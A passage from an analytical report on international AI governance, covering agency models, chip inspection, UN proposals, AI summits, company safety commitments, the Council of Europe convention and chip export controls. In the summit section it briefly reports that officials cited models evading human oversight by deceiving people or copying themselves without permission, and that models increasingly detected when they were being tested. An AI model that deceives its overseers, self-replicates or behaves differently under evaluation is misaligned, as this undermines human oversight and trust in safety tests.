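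Even so, the climate panel is the easiest of these models to copy, because a commission could start work without the United States and China, though it would need evidence from AI developers in both countries.

Civil aviation offers a model for enforcing international standards without a world police force. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards. ICAO also helps countries that struggle to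 meet the standards. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

Shipping and banking have similar systems. Ports can detain ships from countries that neglect the International Maritime Organization's rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls, and many states outside the organisation follow its standards. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This finding is encouraging for the IAIO, though governments may choose such enforcement mainly where they already agree.

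A practical weakness of the comparison with aviation is that an airport can turn away an aircraft, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. Members would need records for each stage of production, like those that trace certified timber from the forest to the shop. Online AI services do not pass through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control systems would have to change.

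Aviation rules also work best on countries that need access to someone else's market. The United States and China are two of the largest markets, so the threat of exclusion would be weakest against the states whose conduct matters most. If both founded the IAIO, few countries could realistically stay outside. If only one did, the IAIO's members would have to give up the other's AI products to put pressure on it, and many third countries use both. Trager and colleagues also expected the major powers' interests in AI regulation to diverge, whereas all of them want safe air travel. The aviation model therefore looks better suited to spreading a standard that the United States and China accept than to making them accept one.

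The AI Safety Project is modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. European governments set up CERN under a 1953 treaty because its machines cost more than any one of them was likely to spend. Barrett cites CERN and the international fusion reactor ITER as examples of how countries can jointly fund research that none would fund alone. AI safety research is likewise expensive, and everyone can benefit from the results.

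Unlike physicists at CERN, who work on their own accelerator, AI safety researchers need to study models that belong to competing companies. Outsiders with deep access to a model might copy its weights or learn how to rebuild it, so Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership and controlling what each researcher can see. However, researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour through an ordinary online interface, and those who study a model's internal workings need its weights but can often use an older model.

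A large international laboratory might also draw safety specialists away from the companies where their advice has the most immediate effect. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to address this. Like CERN, a shared laboratory would also benefit third countries by training scientists from states that could never afford the equipment themselves. Restricting membership to protect company secrets would reduce that benefit.

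### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known example of an exchange between states that have a dangerous technology and states that do not. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from more advanced countries. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons but agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

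Ho and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar exchange for AI, though they call the idea speculative. A country that agreed to regulate AI more strictly, or to restrict its military use, would receive models through the Frontier AI Collaborative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examined how controls on compute could support both an inspection agency and a treaty of this kind. One aim was to assure governments that nobody was secretly training an unsafe frontier model.

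One important part of the NPT bargain transfers badly to AI. Under the treaty, IAEA inspectors verify the declarations of the states without nuclear weapons. An equivalent AI body would inspect Brazil, Kenya and Norway but not American or Chinese laboratories. It might slow the spread of dangerous models to more countries, but it would do nothing to stop the two leaders from cutting corners, which is the main danger in a race. An AI agreement would instead have to place the heaviest duties on the states with the most advanced technology.

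It is also unclear what most third countries would give up. A promise by Nepal not to train a frontier model would require almost no sacrifice and be worth almost nothing to the United States. Middle powers that could build such models, and suppliers of chips or chip-making machines, have more to offer. Smaller states could still contribute, for example by acting against criminal groups that use AI on their territory. That help could be worth paying for, because preventing misuse depends on the weakest participant.

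Open-weight models weaken the reward. If a country breaks its promises, a supplier can cut off its nuclear fuel, and a company can cut off its access to a closed model but not to an open-weight one. Countries also have less reason to accept restrictions in exchange for access as long as good open-weight models are free. The offer would have to include things that remain scarce, such as computing power, training or the strongest closed models.

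Assistance with peaceful uses of a technology can also spread the danger it is meant to contain. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain technological secrets. A reactor and a bomb are different objects, but the same AI model may help chemists find both medicines and poisons. Ho and colleagues accept that the Collaborative might have to exclude some states for this reason. Many countries without access would see it as another exclusive group, particularly if its members alone decided which states were dangerous.

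The nuclear comparison still looks promising in one area. The nuclear-weapon states share an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, which Trager and colleagues think has made the IAEA easier to govern. They see a comparable interest among the great powers in keeping dangerous AI from smaller actors that could threaten them. The United States and China might therefore agree more easily on safeguards against terrorists than on limits on their own laboratories.

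### Inspecting chips instead of software

One objection to any nuclear-style agency is that a model is a file that someone can copy in secret, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its radiation. Supporters of inspection reply that training a frontier model takes a large collection of specialised chips, which, unlike algorithms or datasets, cannot be in two places at once. Only a few firms make the best chips, and a cluster that draws hundreds of megawatts is difficult to hide from its electricity supplier.

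Trager and colleagues suggest a register of AI chips, each with its own identification number. Data centres would account for every chip they bought and report large training runs. An inspector could then compare the manufacturer's sales with the owner's declarations to look for missing chips, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material.

Observers outside a data centre may not be able to tell whether it is training a frontier model or serving millions of users of an older one. Clusters are also less visible than supporters sometimes imply. The survey by Pilz and colleagues missed most of the world's capacity, although governments have sources that researchers lack. A developer could also split a training run among several sites, each below the reporting threshold. Regulators would have to combine records from different providers, some in other countries, to detect this.

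The reply weakens further as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027. The estimate relies on research into image recognition and chip prices, so it is only a rough guide to language models. But even a slower decline would bring models with today's dangerous abilities below a fixed threshold within a few years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to license more and more firms.

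Setting the compute threshold correctly would also require sensitive knowledge. If an American laboratory found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, an international regulator would want to know, because its threshold would be ten times too high. But the laboratory and its government would fear that the news might reach China. The IAEA had a related problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when it agreed to consider information from national intelligence services because secret nuclear sites had been discovered in Iraq. It limited the number of staff who could see the material and punished leaks, and some states briefed only the director general and a few aides. Trager and colleagues think that similar precautions would help with AI, but that leading states would still not share everything.

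Finally, tracking chips gives more information about training than about use. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stolen or openly released model can do harm on machines that no inspector would notice. Developers can also make an existing model much more capable by adding tools and further training. Inspecting large clusters could therefore help enforce a limit on frontier training, perhaps alongside the technical methods researchers have since proposed for verifying compliance. Preventing misuse of existing models would require other measures, such as stronger security for model weights and better defences in the countries that criminals target.

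### The United Nations proposals of 2024

While researchers debated these models, the UN Secretary-General asked an advisory body for proposals that governments might accept sooner. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN, and they served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 with seven recommendations. The last column here is based on the structure the UN had built by January 2026, as described in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

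| Recommendation | Purpose | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Publish annual assessments of AI and shorter reports on new risks | Yes. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue | Let governments and others compare rules and discuss incidents twice a year | Yes, in August 2025, but with one meeting a year |
| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards and find gaps | Not among the bodies they describe |
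| Capacity development network | Connect training centres and give researchers computing power and data | Not among the bodies they describe |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data, models and testing tools in countries that lack them | Not among the bodies they describe |
| Global AI data framework | Agree on principles and model contracts for sharing training data | Not among the bodies they describe |
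| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General | Partly. An office for all digital technologies opened in January 2025 |

The two recommendations that governments followed most closely require little of the leading AI powers, because the scientific panel assesses evidence and the dialogue cannot negotiate binding treaties. The recommendations for spreading AI's benefits had made less progress, and Camelli and de Mooij were still proposing negotiations on shared computing power and a voluntary fund.

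The United Nations advisory body had modest ambitions for the fund. It said that promising advanced compute to everyone was unrealistic, because even rich countries and companies struggled to get enough. The fund was to "put a floor under the AI divide" by paying for things such as shared computers on which local developers could adapt models. It would also accept contributions in kind, such as computing time or training from companies. The fund is closer to an ordinary development programme than to the Frontier AI Collaborative, which might have built its own advanced models.

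The report contains no equivalent of the AI Safety Project, and the standards exchange would compare standards without checking whether countries met them. The advisory body chose a "light, agile structure" because large international institutions are difficult to build. It expected that judgment to change if the risks became more acute. A stronger institution might then take on monitoring, enforcement and emergency responses, as international bodies had done for nuclear and chemical weapons.

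Even the light structure faces the free-rider problem. The UN provided no new money from its regular budget for the dialogue, so it depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations. All member states can attend, whether or not they contribute.

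## AI summits and first agreements, 2023–2026

Governments held a series of summits, each in a different country, and signed short texts that nobody can enforce. They did not build any of the stronger institutions that researchers designed in 2023. Two projects from the summits have lasted: an annual scientific report and a network of government institutes that test AI models. In the same years, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, negotiated a binding treaty.

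### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said the developers of such models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

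The declaration was easy for the United States and China to join. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. No country had to change a law, delay a model or let anyone inspect a laboratory. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African participants.

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced more detailed texts with fewer signatures. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), and ministers of 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement the next day. The United States signed both, while China joined the talks but signed neither, as The Independent reported. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI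 policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future.

The wording can explain at most part of China's reluctance. The leaders promised to promote "democratic values" and supported a G7 code of conduct that China had no part in writing, but the ministers' statement contains neither passage. Brazil and Ireland, which had agreed to the Bletchley text, were also missing from the ministers' list.

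The ministers went further than those at any other summit in describing what would make a model dangerous. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the next summit. Such thresholds could have become the basis of a common limit on frontier models, but the next summit's statement did not include any.

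### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted that summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. Taken at their word, the two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons, since Britain wanted a more demanding text and the United States wanted less regulation.

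Investment drew much of the attention in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private spending on AI in France, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the European Union.

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. On 21 February its organisers announced that the New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsements, and three days later the Indian news agency IANS reported 91 in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States and China both endorsed it, though TIME described China as "all but absent" from the summit. The endorsers also include Iran and Israel, as well as Russia and Ukraine.

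Governments that agree on so little could all accept the New Delhi declaration because it required almost nothing of them. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by India's embassy in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The Bletchley Declaration, which is about as long, refers to risk more than a dozen times. In the New Delhi text, governments mostly "take note of" projects such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of testing tools, and they pledge no money, chips or computing time for any of them.

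*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) calls the summit "a decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Many developing countries had wanted that shift because they needed affordable computing, skills and energy more immediately than protection from a rogue frontier model. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026), many people hoped the summit would help middle powers keep the benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. The summit produced large investment announcements but few firm commitments. TIME likewise found that the summits in Paris and New Delhi served partly as trade fairs for their hosts.

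Most African countries did not endorse even the New Delhi text. The embassy's list of 89 endorsers includes 12 of the continent's 54 countries. Nigeria, which had taken part in the Bletchley summit and signed in Seoul, is not on the list.

| Summit text | Initial endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
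| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations | Yes | Yes |

The Biden administration agreed to the 2023 and 2024 summit texts. The Trump administration refused the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one. The United States and China have never both signed a summit text that describes specific dangerous AI abilities and proposes thresholds for them. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

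### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. His team published an interim version for the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A writing team of over 30 people had full control of the content. Governments and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which commented on drafts but could not veto anything. This process is much faster than the IPCC's line-by-line approval, but governments can ignore the findings more easily. The report makes no policy recommendations.

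China is on the published list of countries that nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, and the United States is not. Many of the writers and senior advisers nevertheless work at American universities and research groups, and two of the senior advisers were professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the staff who run the project, so it depends heavily on two middle powers.

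Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. They found that AI companies had added safeguards to several models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had also become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested. Both findings matter to countries that cannot run such tests and have to rely on developers or foreign governments for them.

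The report's main practical weakness is that it ages quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to Brookings, the UN Scientific Panel estimated a few months later that the length of software tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow to between three and eight times as much before the next annual edition. The team issued two short updates between the first and second editions, which helps, but governments still need people who can follow the subject all year.

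### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models around the time of the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in an international network (*AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly, 2024). They intended to share information about models, monitor incidents and develop joint tests. They also wanted interoperable methods, so that one country could recognise another's results instead of repeating every test.

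The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member.

The institutes began with joint exercises on models that were already public. In one, they tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English. A later exercise covered AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, and looked at leaks of private data, fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises mainly helped the institutes improve and compare their methods. They gave no institute the right to examine a foreign company's unreleased model, and the network could not stop a release.

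The larger members then changed direction. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, giving more prominence to crime and national security. That June the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This narrower, more technical purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved.

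CAISI has continued to test models despite its new name. Brookings reports that CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, an executive order by President Trump invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Brookings could not tell whether this access would support CAISI's tests or run separately from them.

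The arrangement gives third countries test methods and contacts but does not guarantee that they will see the results. An American agency that finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model may share it with close allies, or with nobody. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (Brookings) presented the institutes as a possible basis for wider cooperation. They could still become one, but the network would need more members from the Global South and clearer rules for sharing findings.

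### How far companies kept their promises

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. At Seoul, sixteen agreed to safety commitments, which Britain announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024). They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit explaining how it measured risk and which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

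No government body was responsible for checking whether the 16 companies met their commitments. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) describes how The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, examined what the companies had published. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), by the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a public tracker showing that, after the deadline of 10 February 2025, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

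By then the number of signatories had grown to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), still had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers of open-weight models, had never signed. These gaps are serious because preventing misuse depends on the least careful developer of a capable model.

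The frameworks that do exist vary in quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 54% just by combining the best practices already in use at its competitors.

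These scores measure companies' written policies, not their conduct, against criteria stricter than the Seoul commitments, so they do not mean that companies broke 82% of their promises. A company could publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never writes down.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring conduct, though for a separate set of promises. Its researchers scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the American government in 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, though the true level of protection could be higher because companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Outsiders cannot check, which the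 researchers considered a flaw in the design of the commitments. They recommended that companies publish a report within about six months on what they had done to meet each promise.

The Seoul commitments nevertheless had some effect. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions, such as the European Union and California, were starting to turn some of these practices into law. Companies that operate there now have a legal reason to keep their promises, and users elsewhere may benefit if those companies apply the same precautions everywhere.

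### The Hiroshima process and the 2026 G7 summit

The G7 separately developed similar expectations. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Developers that follow the code test their models for risks before and after release, report incidents, protect their systems from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The code builds on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and the OECD runs a public reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code.

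A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare and helps with monitoring. But participation is voluntary, companies describe their own conduct, and nobody checks their answers. Japan also created a Friends Group for governments outside the G7 that support the process. Members can use the code as a model for their own policies, though they had no vote when the G7 adopted it.

The process had become a lower priority by the time G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Officials had updated the reporting scheme in May, but the leaders did not mention it in any of their texts, according to Brookings. The leaders invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral to a working lunch, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries.

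The leaders' clearest agreement on AI concerned children. They called for age-appropriate systems and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. Child protection has wide support and gives regulators a specific task, but it does little to reduce the dangers of a race between frontier developers.

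### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, would be legally binding on the states that ratify it. Under its 2024 text, a state must identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies. For example, if an office uses AI to refuse someone a benefit and the decision may violate that person's rights, the person should be able to get enough information to contest it and to complain to an authority. States must also appoint independent overseers, consider banning uses incompatible with human rights, and report on their progress within two years of joining.

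The convention's duties are weaker for private companies. A state must apply the convention fully to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticises the resulting lack of clarity, given how much of the technology private companies control.

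The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The security clause assumes that such activities will still comply with international law, including human rights law, so Opinio Juris's description of it as a "blanket exemption" is a little too strong. Another exemption covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Much of the work on a frontier model before release would therefore fall outside the convention, although members must still exchange information about serious risks they discover in research.

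Twenty states and the European Union had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's record of the convention. The United States signed on the first day, under the Biden administration, but has not ratified it. Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory, and no African country has signed. China did not help draft the convention, so it could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing member agreed to invite it.

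The Council of Europe announced on 15 May 2026 that the European Union had become the first to ratify the convention. The European Union will apply it to companies mainly through its AI Act, the broad AI law it adopted in 2024. Brookings notes that the European Union has since postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which will delay part of the convention's practical effect in Europe.

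The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, including at least three members, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

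## Chips, models and dependence, 2022–2026

None of the summit texts gives a third country the right to buy chips or use models. Access depends on suppliers, and since 2022 the United States has increasingly decided whom they may supply. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they applied to TSMC in Taiwan as well as to Nvidia. A year later the United States began requiring licences for AI chip sales to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

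### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set export rules for almost the whole world and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips without restriction, according to the White House (2025). The most restricted group consisted of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. It included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are not significant competitors in AI.

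Every other country was in the middle group, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The grouping even split the European Union's single market, since ten EU members were among the 18 favoured countries and the other 17 members, such as Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group.

Buyers could bring chips into a middle-group country in four ways. The numbers here are equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

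| Route | Limit | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | About 1,700 chips, with no licence and no effect on the national cap | Mostly universities, hospitals and research organisations |
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States | Buyers without trusted status |
| National trusted buyer | 320,000 chips over two years | Approved companies based anywhere outside the most restricted group |
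| Universal trusted buyer | 7% of the company's worldwide AI compute in any one middle-group country | Approved companies based in the United States or one of the 18 favoured countries |

Regulators set the national cap, which ran through 2027, in processing power rather than number of chips. The Washington think tank CSIS converted it to 49,901 H100s, according to the market research firm TrendForce. A country could have bought only half as many chips if each was twice as fast as an H100.

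xAI's Colossus cluster alone had 200,000 chips, four times as many as all ordinary buyers in India could have acquired in three years. Even a country with a government agreement could have acquired only half as many chips as Colossus had. The cap was still about as large as the European Union's entire known capacity in March 2025. It would have been no obstacle to Nepal or Kenya for years, but it would have kept ordinary buyers in India or the Emirates from training frontier models.

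Chips sold to companies with trusted status did not count towards a country's capped allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. To qualify, a company had to meet the American government's strict cloud-security standard and pass checks on its ownership, staff and suppliers. An Indian company that qualified could have bought more chips than Colossus held. But Washington would have decided who qualified, and American cloud companies were well placed to get approval first.

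The Biden administration wanted to stop smuggling and keep frontier training in the United States while ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". As the law firm Steptoe noted, it also introduced the first export controls on model weights, though only for advanced closed models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how restrictions on China and a few other states had become a system governing who could import chips, how many, and where and under what security conditions they could use them.

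The Diplomat (2025) criticised the rule for creating a "two-tiered world order" and predicted that it would probably fail or even backfire. *Computational Resource Control*, from India's MP-IDSA, noted that middle-group countries would have to align their export policies with US policy to get more compute. Supporters could answer that a published cap at least let governments plan.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so the caps never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

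### Deals and export packages

The bureau promised a replacement rule, but the administration also began negotiating with governments one at a time. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership and plans for the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. At Colossus's ratio of chips to electricity, the finished campus would hold over three million chips, more than 60 times the Emirates' cap under the Diffusion Rule. The real number would be lower because newer chips draw more power. The Commerce Department has also approved chips in much smaller batches. In November 2025, for example, it cleared up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

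A rich state with cheap energy and a strategic location can get far more from such a deal than from a quota. Most countries in the Global South have less to bargain with. A deal also depends on political relations, which can change faster than regulations.

The administration set out its wider policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* explains the plan's "full-stack" export packages, which combine several AI technologies into one commercial offer and receive support from government lenders such as the US International Development Finance Corporation. Washington intended to favour countries that joined what it called "America's AI alliance" and matched American export controls against US adversaries. The Biden administration had largely left companies to promote their own products abroad.

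China already sold something similar. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Kenton Thibaut describes Huawei's "AI in a Box" for governments, which often comes with financing and follow-up training in Chinese approaches to technology governance. Thibaut considers China's combination of technology and diplomacy more systematic than the American one. Either country's package can save a small ministry years of work, but it also makes the ministry dependent on one foreign country for everything in it.

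The controls on China outlasted the Diffusion Rule but have become looser. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is less advanced than the Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it had also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and warned of consequences for allowing American chips to train or run Chinese models. A third country that wants to run Chinese models on American chips therefore has to consider American policy as well as price.

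### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing for AI. Its first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Membership had reached 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Newer members include Argentina, Germany, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports.

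India's change of position is striking because the Diffusion Rule had placed it in the middle group little more than a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If they are right, India has good reason to be a member.

The members' commitments are vague. In the *Pax Silica Declaration* they agree to cooperate on investment security, protect sensitive technologies and respond to dumping and overcapacity. The last two are common complaints about China, though the text does not name it. Members will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no quantities, deadlines or procedure for settling disputes. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces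 no new semiconductor policies.

One of the practical projects that followed is Pax Pass, which is meant to speed up shipments of AI equipment through Panama with advance approval and cargo checks.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the European Union on 25 June 2026. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it presented membership as a contribution to the bloc's own "tech sovereignty". Internal disagreements with France had delayed the decision, according to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* Paulic reported for the news service Agence Europe that the European Union reserved its right to regulate as it saw fit. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and that nobody published an impact assessment. The objection has some force even though the declaration is not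 binding, because shared supply chains are hard to leave once companies have built them.

On the same day, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The signatories favour policies that promote growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", although the US government was then barring all foreigners from two American models.

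### From chips to a public service

Suppose a health ministry runs an advice line for rural nurses. A local contractor built it on an American company's closed model, which runs in an American company's cloud on chips from Taiwan. The ministry could lose a different part of the service at each stage of this supply chain.

| Stage | What the ministry could lose | Who could withdraw it | What would still work |
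|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New chips and replacements | The manufacturer, or a government that refuses an export licence | Chips already in the data centre |
| Cloud | Computing time and stored data | The cloud company, or a government with authority over it | Software and data that the ministry has copied elsewhere |
| Model | The model that writes the answers | The developer, or its government | Other models, after testing and adjustment |
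| Public service | Maintenance, updates and language support | The contractor, or the ministry itself if money runs out | Whatever the nurses can do without the advice line |

An export ban on chips works slowly because a data centre can keep using its existing chips for years, although it gradually falls behind. By contrast, losing access to a cloud account or a closed model can stop a service the same day.

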